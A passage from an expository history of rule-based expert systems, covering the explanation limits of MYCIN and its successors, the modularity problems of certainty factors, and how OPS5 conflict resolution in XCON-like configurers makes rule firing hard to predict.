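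They describe MYCIN's knowledge as "compiled". A rule that leads directly from A to B may stand for a longer chain that passes through two intermediate concepts. If nobody routinely measures those concepts, only the short version matters in practice, but a student who doesn't know them has to memorise a scattered collection of rules. Clancey used the same word but cautioned that the people who wrote the rules had recorded habits of reasoning that had already lost the unnecessary steps, rather than deliberately compressing a longer argument.

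Buchanan and Shortliffe also concede that MYCIN gave physicians only a narrow view of its reasoning and did not let them see quickly why it reasoned as it did. They attribute this partly to rules that "often mix strategy and tactics" and are therefore difficult to understand in isolation, although the group had meant each rule to make sense on its own. They add that MYCIN's rules, which all take the form of if-then statements, do not distinguish between definitions, causal links, statistical correlations and chance associations.

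They did not regard the simple format as a mistake, though. MYCIN had performed at the level of specialists with it, and the same simplicity had made the explanation program possible. They thought separating the types of knowledge would make a rule base easier to build, maintain and understand, but said they had limited experience with systems that did this.

### NEOMYCIN: writing down the strategy

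Clancey and Letsinger rebuilt MYCIN's knowledge as a new program, NEOMYCIN, so that GUIDON could teach diagnostic strategy. They wrote the strategy as a separate set of rules that mention no particular disease. When two hypotheses under consideration differ in some feature of the disease process, such as its location or how it develops over time, one rule makes the program ask a question that distinguishes between them. Another makes it pursue unusual causes if there are any. They put the medical knowledge in a hierarchy of diseases, causal rules, and rules that connect findings with diagnoses. They also wrote separate rules for screening facts, like the one about children and alcoholism.

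With this arrangement, the program could explain a question by giving the goal behind it, such as broadening the list of possible causes. Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, used it to generate explanations that state general principles a student could apply to other cases. NEOMYCIN did less to solve the problem of the tetracycline rule. It stored the steps that justify a medical association mostly as text, because experts do not think through those steps when diagnosing a patient.

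Taking MYCIN's rules apart required many hours of consultation with the people who had written them. Clancey and Letsinger found that the hardest part of designing NEOMYCIN was formalising the strategy, which they did by studying records of experts solving cases. They also had to change the engine so that new information could lead to new goals. Their published demonstration uses a cut-down version, generally with one or two rules for each hypothesis, and they acknowledge that they did not yet understand how urgency, cost and human values enter into diagnosis. Preliminary runs needed fewer questions than MYCIN and gave comparable results.

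Clancey later identified another drawback. Suppose a program follows the maxim "ask general questions first", and its builder replaces the maxim with the conditions that justify it, such as being in a hurry or looking for something rare. The program then needs information about how common each finding is and whether the doctor is in a hurry. It may also skip a helpful general question because the builder's conditions don't hold.

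### XPLAIN: keeping the programmer's reasons

William Swartout took a different approach to the missing justifications. His test case was a program from MIT that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is dangerous in excess. The program generated explanations by translating its code and a record of its execution into English. When it prompted for the patient's calcium level and the physician typed "why?", it displayed an explanation that the main goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. Other explanations included bookkeeping that was necessary for the computer but likely to confuse a doctor, such as adding a condition to a list of reasons for reducing the dose.

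A programmer needs to know the reasons for a program's steps to write it, but the program can run without them, so they are left out of the code. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compared such a program to a cook who can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. He found this problem in a program that stored its knowledge as procedures, so it is not limited to rules.

His solution was to have the computer write the advisory program and record how it did so. The builder supplies a model of the facts and a set of general principles for action. One fact is that too much digitalis makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a fatal rhythm. Another is that high calcium and low potassium have the same effect. One principle is roughly that the program should check for any finding that would add to a drug's dangerous effects,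 and reduce the dose if it is present. XPLAIN's automatic programmer searches the facts for everything that fits this principle, finds high calcium and low potassium, and writes a step for each.

When the finished program asks about potassium, the physician can now ask why and get a medical answer. Low potassium and digitalis both make the heart prone to the same dangerous disturbance, so the program reduces the dose if potassium is low. If the physician then asks why the program needs to know about calcium, it gives a shorter answer that points out the analogy with potassium.

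MYCIN's trace was trustworthy because it recorded what the engine had done, and XPLAIN applied the same idea to how the program was written. A paragraph attached to a rule, like the one about burns in GUIDON, may not match the rule, because somebody can change one and forget the other. XPLAIN's justifications could still be wrong if the facts or principles were wrong, but the program would then contain the same mistake.

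In return, the builder had to state the facts and principles of the field explicitly and have a program that could turn them into working code. Swartout simplified that task by leaving out several standard problems of automatic programming, such as choosing between alternative implementations and recovering from a dead end. He rebuilt major portions of the digitalis program, but not all of it. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows had also asked what the program's own questions meant, for example whether "stable" kidney function could include function that was stable but abnormal. XPLAIN did not address questions of this kind.

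### Explanations for different users

Once a program contains a full causal chain, its explanations can easily include more than people want to know. *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1981) describes a prototype that adjusted the amount of detail to the user. Its knowledge was a network of concepts linked by rules, and the builder gave each concept numerical ratings for complexity and importance. Users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10.

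In one example, the program explains how overactive parathyroid glands cause kidney stones. The full chain runs through a chemical messenger in cells, the activity of cells that break down bone, the loss of bone, high calcium in the blood and high calcium in the urine. The program always includes both ends of the chain, and selects concepts whose complexity lies between the user's expertise and two points above it. It tells a user with an expertise of 3 only that the gland disorder raises calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. For a user at level 6, it adds the bone cells, the loss of bone and the urine. Calcium in the blood has a complexity of 3, which is too low for this user, but the program keeps it because its importance is 8. Either user can ask for more detail.

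Wallis and Shortliffe's prototype could also explain inferences that run from effect to cause. For example, a certain substance in the fluid around a fetus can suggest that the fetus's red blood cells are breaking down. The program described how the breakdown produces the substance, then listed other possible sources to show why the inference is uncertain.

The builder had to supply all the complexity and importance numbers by hand, and to write a short text wherever a mechanism was too detailed to encode. Causal rules alone were not enough for diagnosis, because the probability of a disease given a symptom depends on how common the disease is and what else could cause the symptom, as well as on how often the disease causes it. The builder therefore had to get separate estimates from experts for reasoning from symptoms to diseases. The prototype accepted questions only in a constrained format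 and had no English interface, so the published dialogues are tidied versions of what it did.

These methods did not become standard. In *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System* (1990), Tong reported that almost all commercial tools for building expert systems had adopted trace-based explanations like MYCIN's. Most could explain the knowledge itself only by displaying text that someone had attached to the rules.

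### Readable to whom?

These critiques count most against readability, one of the three senses of transparency. A person can follow every word of the tetracycline rule without understanding why it is right, and can read Rule 535 without knowing which of its conditions express medical knowledge. The hope that people could understand each rule by itself was therefore only partly met.

Clancey's criticisms apply much less to traceability. He did not find that MYCIN's trace misreported its reasoning, and a physician could still use it to find and challenge a doubtful step. But the trace couldn't show why a rule was sound or why the program tried it at that point. Clancey's analysis also gives a reason to be careful when changing rules, although predictability was not his subject. If a knowledge engineer removed the age condition from Rule 535 because it seemed medically irrelevant, the program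 would ask about alcoholism even when the patient was a small child.

In 1993 Clancey still defended the distinction between strategy, structure and supporting reasons, but he no longer thought of a justification as objective proof that a rule was correct. He had also come to think that whether a system is a "glass box" depends on how its design relates to the practices of the people who use it. This fits what happened with MYCIN, where specialists in infectious disease could often supply the missing medical knowledge from their own training, while students and later maintainers had to ask the specialists.

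## Can rules that weigh evidence be written independently of one another?

Most of MYCIN's rules carry a certainty factor, such as the 0.8 in the rule that identifies *Neisseria*. McCarthy and the MYCIN group hoped that people could improve a program by adding statements to it while knowing little about what it already contained. To add a rule with a certainty factor in this way, a person would have to choose the number without studying the rest of the rule base. Whether that is possible depends on how the engine combines the numbers.

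### How weak evidence adds up

When two rules support the same conclusion with certainty factors x and y, MYCIN gives the conclusion a certainty of x + y − xy. The second rule closes a fraction y of the gap between x and 1, so two rules of 0.5 give 0.75. The order of the rules makes no difference. Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model* also describes chains of rules, in which the engine multiplies a rule's certainty factor by the certainty of its conditions, using the least certain condition if AND joins several.

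MYCIN also uses a threshold, generally treating a condition as true only if its certainty is above 0.2. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter in Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book on MYCIN, explains this as a practical measure to stop the engine from pursuing very weak leads and asking the physician unnecessary questions.

Suppose a patient's findings satisfy two rules that each give evidence of 0.1 for *Streptococcus*. Together they give 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.19. This is below the threshold, so MYCIN ignores *Streptococcus*, and any rule that requires it as a condition fails. Someone then adds a third rule, for another finding that the patient has, and cautiously gives it 0.1 too. The total becomes 0.19 + 0.1 − 0.019 = 0.271. Rules that test for *Streptococcus* can now run, and they may lead MYCIN to ask the physician new questions. If one of these rules has a certainty factor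 of 0.8 and its other conditions are certain, it contributes 0.8 × 0.271, or about 0.22, to its own conclusion, which is enough to pass the threshold again and trigger further rules.

The third rule looks harmless, and it would be in a patient with none of the other findings. Its author can't tell what it will do by reading it, because its effect depends on two other rules and a constant in the engine.

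Buchanan and Shortliffe acknowledge in *Major Lessons from This Work* that the method relies on relatively few rules applying at any point. Otherwise many small pieces of evidence push every hypothesis to 0.99, and the program can no longer tell strong hypotheses from weak ones. If each rule supports a hypothesis with a certainty of 0.1, the total after n rules is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which passes 0.99 at the 44th rule. With a certainty of 0.3, it takes only 13 rules. Buchanan and Shortliffe report that this never became a serious problem when MYCIN was applied to infectious diseases.

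The strength of a conclusion also depends on how the knowledge engineer divides the evidence among rules. Suppose any of three findings suggests an organism with a strength of 0.1. One rule with the findings joined by OR is logically equivalent to three separate rules, one for each finding. But if a patient has all three findings, the separate rules give 0.271 and the single rule gives 0.1, because the engine uses only the strongest condition in an OR.

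Evidence against a conclusion caused a different problem. MYCIN originally subtracted the total evidence against a conclusion from the total evidence for it. Eight or nine fairly strong rules might bring the support to 0.999, and a single opposing rule of 0.8 would reduce it to 0.199, just under the threshold. Around 1977 Bill van Melle changed the formula for combining values x and y of opposite sign to (x + y) / (1 − min(|x|, |y|)), which gives about 0.99 in this case. This changed the combined effect of existing rules that nobody had edited.

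### The argument over Victor Yu's numbers

In February 1976 the group argued by email about how to choose certainty factors, and *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reprints the messages. Victor Yu, a physician, was writing rules for meningitis. He gave many of them certainty factors such as 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15, so that several weak clinical signs together could pass the threshold. Carli Scott reported that Yu had found this scale by adjusting rules until they worked with the threshold and the combining formula. He now applied the scale consistently, and when he disliked the program's answer, he looked for missing medical information to add instead of adjusting a rule's number.

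Clancey objected that nobody had a sure sense of how 0.05 differed from 0.1. He also doubted that Yu or anyone else could weigh a finding independently of its context. A physician who saw a combination of findings that made no medical sense would want to know why, but the formula would just add them up. He preferred to put such findings into a single rule, so that an expert would have judged the combination. Yu answered that he had kept them apart because he believed they were independent, and because separate rules covered subtle clinical situations he would otherwise have missed.

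Jan Aikins, another member of the group, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without damaging Yu's system. Yu thought this would be easier than adding one to MYCIN's older rules for blood infections, because his scale gave the newcomer reference points. He thought an outsider's addition to the older rules would probably make the system malfunction.

A few days later Clancey circulated a memo in which he concluded that the problem was a general one and not peculiar to Yu's small numbers. His example was a program for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, with three rules about whether it will rain:

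- A forecast of a 20 percent chance of rain is weak evidence for rain (0.1).
- Summer is strong evidence against rain (−0.9).
- Many clouds are weak evidence for rain (0.1).

On a cloudy summer day with that forecast, the subtraction method gives −0.71 and Van Melle's later formula gives about −0.88, but Clancey's own judgment was 0.5. He gave clouds and a 20 percent forecast little weight in winter, when both are common, but much more in summer, when he expected neither.

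Clancey proposed testing whether rules are independent by comparing, for every set of rules that could succeed together, the expert's judgment of all the evidence at once with the total from the formula. If the two differ, the combination needs a rule of its own. The test is clear but hard to carry out, because even ten rules about one conclusion can combine in over a thousand ways. Clancey admitted he had long assumed that "because a rule looks like a discrete object it is necessarily modular". He found that Shortliffe had already called, in his thesis, for grouping dependent evidence into single rules and screening new rules for improper interactions.

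Buchanan and Shortliffe later described the dispute as one between two styles of writing rules. In the first, experts set each number from their own experience of how much the evidence should strengthen the conclusion, and trust that numbers set too high will roughly balance those set too low. In the second, the author looks up rules with similar evidence or conclusions. If an existing rule gives 0.8 and the new evidence seems about as strong, the new rule should get about 0.8. The second style gives more consistent numbers, but it abandons the idea that an author can write a rule without consulting other rules.

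### Syntactic and semantic modularity

David Heckerman and Eric Horvitz, also at Stanford, argued that the problem was more fundamental than MYCIN's formula. Their 1986 paper, *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, distinguished two claims that people had been making together. A rule base is syntactically modular if people can add or delete a rule without editing the others. It is semantically modular if doing so also leaves the truth or strength of the others unchanged. Heckerman and Horvitz found both ideas, not clearly distinguished, in Davis and King's account of the advantages of rules.

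MYCIN's rules are syntactically modular by design. For semantic modularity, Heckerman and Horvitz gave a formal definition:

CF(H, E, e) = CF(H, E, ∅)

Here H is a hypothesis, E is new evidence, e is whatever else is known when E arrives, and ∅ means that nothing else is known. The equation requires E to change belief in H by the same amount whether or not e is known. MYCIN relied on this assumption, because each rule had a single number that could not vary with e.

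Rules that hold with certainty can be written independently of one another. If two lines are parallel, they do not intersect, and nothing else we learn about them will change that. Another rule could contradict this one but could not otherwise weaken it. An uncertain rule is different because it leaves out exceptions. An alarm usually means a burglary, but further evidence may show whether a particular alarm is an exception.

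One example in Heckerman and Horvitz's *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (1987) involves three jars of jelly beans. The first jar contains one black bean and one white, the second two white, and the third two black. Someone hands you a jar at random, and you draw one bean at a time without looking inside, putting each back before drawing again. How strongly does a black bean suggest that you have the mixed jar?

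| Earlier draw | Probability of the mixed jar before drawing black | Probability after drawing black |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| White | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black | 1/3 | 1/5 |

A black bean on the first draw is not evidence for or against the mixed jar. After a white bean, it proves that the jar is the mixed one, because only that jar contains both colours. After another black bean, it is evidence against the mixed jar, because two black beans in a row are more likely from the jar that contains only black beans. The certainty factor for "if the bean is black, then it is the mixed jar" therefore has to be 0, 1 or −0.5, depending on the earlier draw, but a MYCIN rule can have only one certainty factor. A knowledge engineer can write a separate rule for each sequence of draws, but the number of rules then grows with the number of draws, and the rules no longer reflect the simple structure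 of the problem.

Heckerman and Horvitz show that semantic modularity requires the pieces of evidence to be independent of each other both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. The jar example doesn't meet this requirement when the hypothesis is false, because "not the mixed jar" covers both the white jar and the black jar, and an earlier draw changes which of these it is likely to be. The same difficulty arises whenever several pieces of evidence bear on three or more hypotheses of which exactly one is true. Identifying an organism is a problem of this type, and MYCIN had 120 organisms on its list.

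MYCIN's formula can be exactly right if the pieces of evidence are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Heckerman explains that a positive certainty factor can be read as 1 − 1/λ, where λ is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Combining two rules by x + y − xy then multiplies their values of λ, as Bayes' theorem requires. On this reading, a rule with a certainty factor of 0.1 has a λ of about 1.11, and 44 such rules together multiply the odds in favour of the hypothesis by about 103.

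The 0.99 measures how far the evidence should shift belief and should not be read as the resulting belief. If the hypothesis started with one chance in a thousand, 44 independent rules would raise it only to about 9 percent. In *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Horvitz and Heckerman found this confusion in MYCIN and in INTERNIST-1, a program for diagnosis in internal medicine. INTERNIST-1's builders asked experts how strongly a finding should make them consider a disease, which is close to asking for the final probability, and then added the answers together as if they were changes in belief.

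Horvitz and Heckerman also explain why builders kept assuming modularity where it didn't hold. The assumption let them ignore complicated interactions among evidence, which made it easier to collect and explain rules and to maintain the rule base. These were much the same advantages that had first made rules attractive.

### How much did this matter in MYCIN?

The group's practical reply was that MYCIN gave good advice anyway. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much its advice depended on the exact certainty factors. They reran the ten cases from the formal evaluation of the meningitis rules after rounding every certainty factor to a coarser scale. MYCIN normally allowed a thousand steps between 0 and 1. With five intervals, for example, the only positive values left were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

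| Intervals between 0 and 1 | Cases (of 10) with unchanged therapy | Cases (of 10) with unchanged organisms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 5 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 |

Seven of the ten patients would have received the same drugs even with only 0.5 and 1 as positive values. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives several reasons. MYCIN's chains of rules were short, and a single rule often settled a conclusion, so the engine seldom combined many numbers. One drug can also treat many organisms, so a change in the diagnosis often did not change the prescription.

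This is good evidence that rule authors did not need to worry about the difference between 0.7 and 0.8. It also counts against Yu's view that the meningitis rules were sensitive to their numbers, since rounding to the nearest of four intervals turns every 0.1 into 0, and eight of the ten cases still came out the same. But the experiment used only ten cases and did not test the question Heckerman and Horvitz raised. Clancey and Cooper changed the precision of the numbers in a finished rule base. They did not add rules or compare cases with independent evidence to cases with overlapping evidence, so their result doesn't show whether the program counted the same evidence twice.

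Buchanan and Shortliffe saw overlap as partly a benefit. Medical data are often wrong or missing, so they wanted several lines of reasoning to lead to the same conclusion. For example, a high fever and a high white cell count both indicate how severe an infection is, so if one is missing, the system can still use the other. They admit that this redundancy conflicts with the independence that certainty factors assume, because when all the evidence is present, the engine has no safeguard against counting related findings more than once.

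They list four remedies, which they call "not entirely satisfactory". Rule writers can check for overlapping rules as they enter them, group dependent findings into one rule, or arrange rules in a hierarchy, where a general finding counts for little and a more specific one strengthens the case. They can also set the numbers on dependent rules as a compromise between cases where all the data are available and cases where most are missing. Each remedy requires the rule writer to know what the other rules contain.

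The group also had reasons for keeping a method it knew was imperfect. In January 1976 Shortliffe had outlined five alternatives and favoured considering one that accounted for each hypothesis's initial probability. The group never built it, partly for lack of time but mostly because MYCIN was performing well. Some members also preferred to ask experts for one number per rule instead of two or more. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* concedes that certainty factors would have been less reliable if MYCIN had needed to pick a single best diagnosis, but it only had to find a group of likely organisms and choose drugs that covered them.

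### Writing the dependencies down

In *Process, Structure, and Modularity in Reasoning with Uncertainty* (1988), Bruce D'Ambrosio of Oregon State University answered Heckerman and Horvitz with a program that kept rules but gave them more structure. He represents the jars as three alternatives, exactly one of which is true, and writes rules for the probability of each colour given each jar. The program uses these rules to calculate the probability of each jar after each draw. It gives the all-white jar a probability of 0.67 after one white bean and 0.8 after two. The rules need to be written only once and remain correct for any sequence of draws.

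His second example concerns early news reports that the Chernobyl nuclear accident had killed thousands of people. One report gives the claim a probability of 0.7. When a second arrives, the program assumes that the two are independent and raises the probability to 0.91, which is also what MYCIN's formula would give for two rules of 0.7. But the program records this assumption and withdraws it when new information shows that both reports came from the same source. The probability then returns to 0.7.

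This makes the dependence on other evidence visible and correctable. But it doesn't restore the original hope, because somebody still has to tell the program which hypotheses are alternatives and how sources might be related. D'Ambrosio describes the program as an early prototype that was barely fast enough for his experiments, and he had not yet begun to explore how it might explain its results.

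Heckerman and Horvitz favoured belief networks, which are diagrams of uncertain quantities joined by arrows. An arrow means that the probability of the quantity it points to may depend on the quantity it comes from. Each quantity has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities that point to it. Heckerman illustrates these networks with the example of Mr. Holmes, whose two neighbours call to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. Holmes then hears a radio report of an earthquake, which could also have set off the alarm.

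With the probabilities in Heckerman's network, the calls imply a 17 percent chance that the alarm really is ringing and a 0.16 percent chance of a burglary. The radio report raises the first figure to 73 percent but lowers the second to 0.06 percent, because an earthquake would explain the alarm. A rule of the form "if alarm, then burglary" would wrongly raise the certainty of a burglary here, because it does so whenever the certainty of the alarm rises, whatever the reason. In the network, "burglary" and "earthquake" both point to "alarm", and the standard calculations of probability account for the interaction between them.

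Belief networks are modular in a weaker sense. Suppose Mr. Holmes remembers that it is April Fools' Day and that he played a trick on his neighbour last year. Heckerman and Horvitz add "April fools" to a version of the network with one telephone call, and draw an arrow from it to that call. They then need to revise only the table for the call. If the knowledge engineer had instead written a rule for each combination of observations, the new possibility would double the number of rules. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe conclude that belief networks overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors, which Shortliffe had helped to invent.

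The case against certainty factors was mainly mathematical, and Onísko, Lucas and Druzdzel (2001) observed that most comparisons of rule-based and probabilistic systems had been theoretical. Belief networks also require more from their builders, because an expert adding a quantity must first decide which existing quantities it affects and which affect it. The probability tables can grow quickly. A quantity with ten possible yes-or-no causes needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations of them unless the expert can justify a simplification.

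## Why is it hard to foresee which rule will fire next?

Each XCON rule changes a partly built configuration, for example by putting a disk drive in a cabinet, and that change affects which rules can fire afterwards. To predict the finished configuration, a person has to know what each rule does and the order in which the rules will fire, which the inference engine mostly determines.

### How OPS5 chooses a rule

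McDermott wrote the first version of XCON in OPS4 and later moved it to OPS5, both rule languages that Charles Forgy developed at Carnegie Mellon. OPS5 divides the engine's usual loop into three steps, called match, select and act. In the match step, the engine lists every way to satisfy each rule's conditions. In the select step, it chooses one entry from the list by conflict resolution, and in the act step it carries out that rule's actions.

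The run continues until the list is empty or a rule halts it. Each entry on the list is an instantiation, meaning a rule together with the facts that satisfy it. If three disk drives are waiting to be placed, the rule for placing disks has at least three instantiations.

To choose among them, the engine numbers facts as they enter working memory, and gives a fact a new number whenever it changes. OPS5's LEX strategy then works through four criteria:

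- **No repeats.** The engine drops any instantiation that has already fired. Otherwise a rule could go on firing on the same facts forever.
- **Recency.** The engine compares the newest fact in each instantiation and prefers the newer one. If these tie, it compares the next newest, and so on. If one instantiation runs out of facts first, the longer one wins.
- **Specificity.** If the instantiations still tie, the engine prefers the rule with more tests in its conditions.
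- **Arbitrary choice.** If that doesn't settle the matter, the engine simply picks one.

Recency keeps the program working on what it has just started, and specificity lets a rule for a special case override a general one. In a paper on conflict resolution strategies, McDermott and Forgy argued that a rule base meant to grow and meet unexpected demands needs different support from its engine than one that people can craft carefully by hand for a restricted setting. A good strategy should let a maintainer add a rule and have it fire at the right time without editing the others.

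McDermott reports that it often made no difference which of the satisfied rules fired, but that XCON relied heavily on the engine's preference for special cases. When one instantiation contained all the facts of another plus others, the engine chose the larger one. In the prototype, each group of rules for a subtask included a very general rule that tested whether the subtask was finished. Because every other applicable rule in the group was more specific, the general rule fired last, and a reader could not have learned this from that rule alone.

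### A missing cable

Suppose a small configurer has four rules:

- **Disk rule:** IF a disk drive has no place AND a cabinet has a free slot, THEN put the disk drive in that cabinet.
- **Tape rule:** IF a tape drive has no place AND a cabinet has a free slot, THEN put the tape drive in that cabinet.
- **New-cabinet rule:** IF a drive has no place AND no cabinet has a free slot, THEN add an empty cabinet to the order.
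- **Cable rule:** IF a disk drive and its controller (the circuit board that operates it) are in the same cabinet, THEN add a cable to connect them.

An order comes in, and working memory contains four numbered facts:

1. The disk controller is in Cabinet A.
2. Cabinet A has one free slot.
3. The tape drive has no place.
4. The disk drive has no place.

In the first cycle, facts 4 and 2 satisfy the Disk rule, and facts 3 and 2 satisfy the Tape rule. Fact 4 is newer than fact 3, so the engine fires the Disk rule. The disk drive takes the last slot in Cabinet A, and the updated facts about the drive and the cabinet become facts 5 and 6.

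Two rules can now fire. Facts 5 and 1 satisfy the Cable rule, and fact 3 satisfies the New-cabinet rule because there is no cabinet for the tape drive. The engine chooses the Cable rule by recency, and the rule adds the cable. In the third cycle, the disk drive and the controller are still in the same cabinet, but the engine doesn't repeat an instantiation, so it fires the New-cabinet rule. The Tape rule then puts the tape drive in Cabinet B, and the run ends with a complete order.

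Later, the people who run these machines ask for tape drives to go in the first cabinet, where they can reach the reels easily. A maintainer adds a rule for cases where both drives are waiting:

- **Tape-first rule:** IF a tape drive has no place AND a disk drive has no place AND a cabinet has a free slot, THEN put the tape drive in that cabinet.

The same order comes in again. Facts 4, 3 and 2 satisfy the Tape-first rule. This rule and the Disk rule both use fact 4, the newest, so the next newest fact decides between them. The Tape-first rule's is fact 3 and the Disk rule's is fact 2, so the Tape-first rule fires, and the two runs differ from there on.

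| Cycle | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disk rule: disk drive goes in Cabinet A | Tape-first rule: tape drive goes in Cabinet A |
| 2 | Cable rule: cable added | New-cabinet rule: Cabinet B added |
| 3 | New-cabinet rule: Cabinet B added | Disk rule: disk drive goes in Cabinet B |
| 4 | Tape rule: tape drive goes in Cabinet B | No rule matches, and the run ends |

After the change, the disk drive is in Cabinet B and its controller is in Cabinet A. The Cable rule never fires, so the order goes out without a cable.

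The maintainer edited none of the old rules, and the new rule does exactly what people asked for. The new rule doesn't mention cables or controllers. Because the Cable rule doesn't mention tape drives, even a maintainer who looked up every rule about tape drives before making the change would not have found it.

The trace is also of limited help, because the Cable rule did not fire and so the trace contains nothing about cables. Someone who already knew that a cable was missing could work backwards to the cause and add a rule for drives and controllers in different cabinets. But someone, perhaps the technician who unpacks the machine, first has to notice that the cable is missing.

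McDermott mentions the same mechanism in XCON. He writes that adding knowledge was straightforward because a rule will fire whenever it applies, unless a more specific rule fires first and changes the situation so that the more general rule no longer applies.

### Dependencies that appear in no rule

Rules affect each other only through working memory, so a maintainer can't find out what depends on a rule by searching for calls to it, as a programmer can with a procedure. The Tape-first rule affects the Cable rule by using up a slot, which changes where the disk drive goes. To discover this, the maintainer has to compare what each rule changes with what every other rule tests, then follow the effects through the rules in between. XCON had 772 rules in June 1980, which makes about 595,000 ordered pairs in which the first rule might affect the second.

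Davis and King trace the difficulty to a principle associated with such systems, that "any rule can fire at any time". This makes a rule base very responsive to new facts, but whoever writes an action has to consider how any rule in the system might respond to it.

Builders found ways to regain control over the order in which rules fire. For example, a rule can leave a special symbol in working memory that only one other rule tests for. Davis and King compare this to sending a private message through a public channel, and point out that the first rule has in effect called the second, as in a conventional program. But a later reader has to work out what the symbol is for.

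Conflict resolution can also mislead people. In *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991) blame the unpredictability of rule firings on the complicated strategy that implicitly controls them. Their example is a standard puzzle in which a monkey uses a ladder to fetch bananas from the ceiling. A programmer adds a rule that the monkey should give up if the object is fixed to the ceiling, like a fan. They argue that OPS5 would not treat the new rule as more specific, because OPS5 measures specificity by the number of conditions.

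Their example works differently. OPS5 counts the individual tests inside the conditions, and the new rule has one more than the old one, so it would fire first. But the new rule, as printed, only records a failure and leaves the original goal active. The old rule would therefore stay on the list and could fire next, giving the monkey the goal of moving the ladder. Even specialists writing about predictability misjudged an example with two competing rules.

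The general complaint still holds, because a count of tests is only a rough guide to which rule covers the narrower set of cases. Yen and colleagues built CLASP, a system that uses the definitions of terms to work out which rule is narrower. If a programmer has defined "fixed on" as a kind of "on", CLASP can infer that a rule about objects fixed on the ceiling is narrower than one about objects on the ceiling. The programmer also states how to choose when several methods apply, and can check the ranking before running anything. Their experiments used only the monkey puzzle, with 2 rules and 14 methods.

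Another option is to write rules about which rule to prefer. People can read and debate these preferences, which they can't easily do with recency, but the preferences can conflict just as the original rules did. The University of Hamburg's *Pattern-directed Inference Systems*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a chemical spill. One rule recommends treatment A, which is expensive but safe, for sulfuric acid. Another recommends treatment B, which is cheap but dangerous, for any acid. A rule that prefers cheap treatments selects B, while a rule that prefers safe ones selects A, so the builder needs a further rule to choose between these preferences.

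### Termination and confluence

Two properties would make a rule base easier to predict. A rule base *terminates* on a set of starting facts if the run eventually stops. It is *confluent* on those facts if every possible firing order leads to the same final contents of working memory. Someone who knew that a rule base had both properties could predict its results without considering conflict resolution.

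The configurer's original four rules terminate, because the number of drives to place is limited and each disk drive gets at most one cable. But they are not confluent. If the Tape rule fires before the Disk rule, the disk drive ends up in Cabinet B without a cable. This could have happened before the maintainer changed anything, because recency would have favoured the tape drive if the disk drive had entered working memory first. The configurer had worked only because orders happened to list the tape drive first. Nobody had written down that assumption, and the new rule exposed it.

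No procedure can decide, for every rule base, whether it terminates. Davis and King note that rules can imitate any Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation a real one can. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every such machine and input, whether the machine will halt. A procedure that worked for every rule base would solve this problem, because one could translate the machine and its input into rules and check whether they terminate.

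A similar argument applies to confluence. We can add two rules to a set that imitates a machine, both able to fire only after the machine has halted. If a certain field is empty, one rule writes "red" in it and the other writes "blue". The final result then depends on the order of firing if and only if the machine halts. A general procedure for checking confluence would therefore reveal whether the machine halts.

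These results do not rule out checking particular rule bases, or rule bases that meet certain restrictions. Much of the work on such restrictions came from database research. *An overview of production rules in database systems* (Hanson and Widom, 1993) describes how rules inside a database can enforce constraints, keep derived data up to date and control versions. Maintainers of these rules had the same trouble as the maintainers of XCON. *Handling Termination in a Logical Language for Active Rules* quotes a 1995 warning from Alexander Aiken and his colleagues that rule processing "can become a nightmare for the database rule programmer".

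Aiken, Jennifer Widom and Joseph Hellerstein developed tests that a program can apply to database rules without running them. To check whether the rules will always stop, the program draws an arrow from one rule to another if the first rule's action can trigger the second. If the arrows form no loop, every run must stop. If there is a loop, the run may still stop, but a person has to show why, for example because a rule in the loop only deletes records and will eventually run out of them.

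To test for confluence, the program checks whether rules commute, meaning that firing them in either order has the same result. It looks for signs that they might not, such as one rule triggering or disabling another, changing data that another reads, or writing to the same data. It checks pairs of rules that could be ready to fire at the same time with no priority between them, along with other rules that these could trigger before both have fired. If all of them commute and every run stops, the firing order can't affect the final result.

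These tests are conservative, so they also flag harmless rule bases. In the configurer, the Disk rule updates the cabinet, which can trigger the Disk rule again for another drive. This loop is harmless because each firing leaves one fewer drive to place. The confluence test would also flag the Disk and Tape rules, because either can take the slot the other needs. That warning would be correct, but a program that allocates limited space will contain many such pairs.

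A maintainer can respond to the alarm by giving one rule priority. This sets the sequence in which the rules fire but doesn't ensure that the sequence is a good one. If the Tape rule always fires first, the configurer will produce the same equipment order without a cable every time.

### Automation rules in offices and homes

Many organisations now run far more rules than XCON had in 1980. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment built on ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage equipment, user accounts and support requests. The environment contains about 4,800 business rules and 55 active workflows, longer automated procedures that can involve several steps and systems.

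One of the workflows lowers a user's security clearance by one level when someone assigns them a piece of equipment and they then have more than three pieces. Another runs when a user's clearance changes, and takes away any equipment that requires a higher clearance than the user now has.

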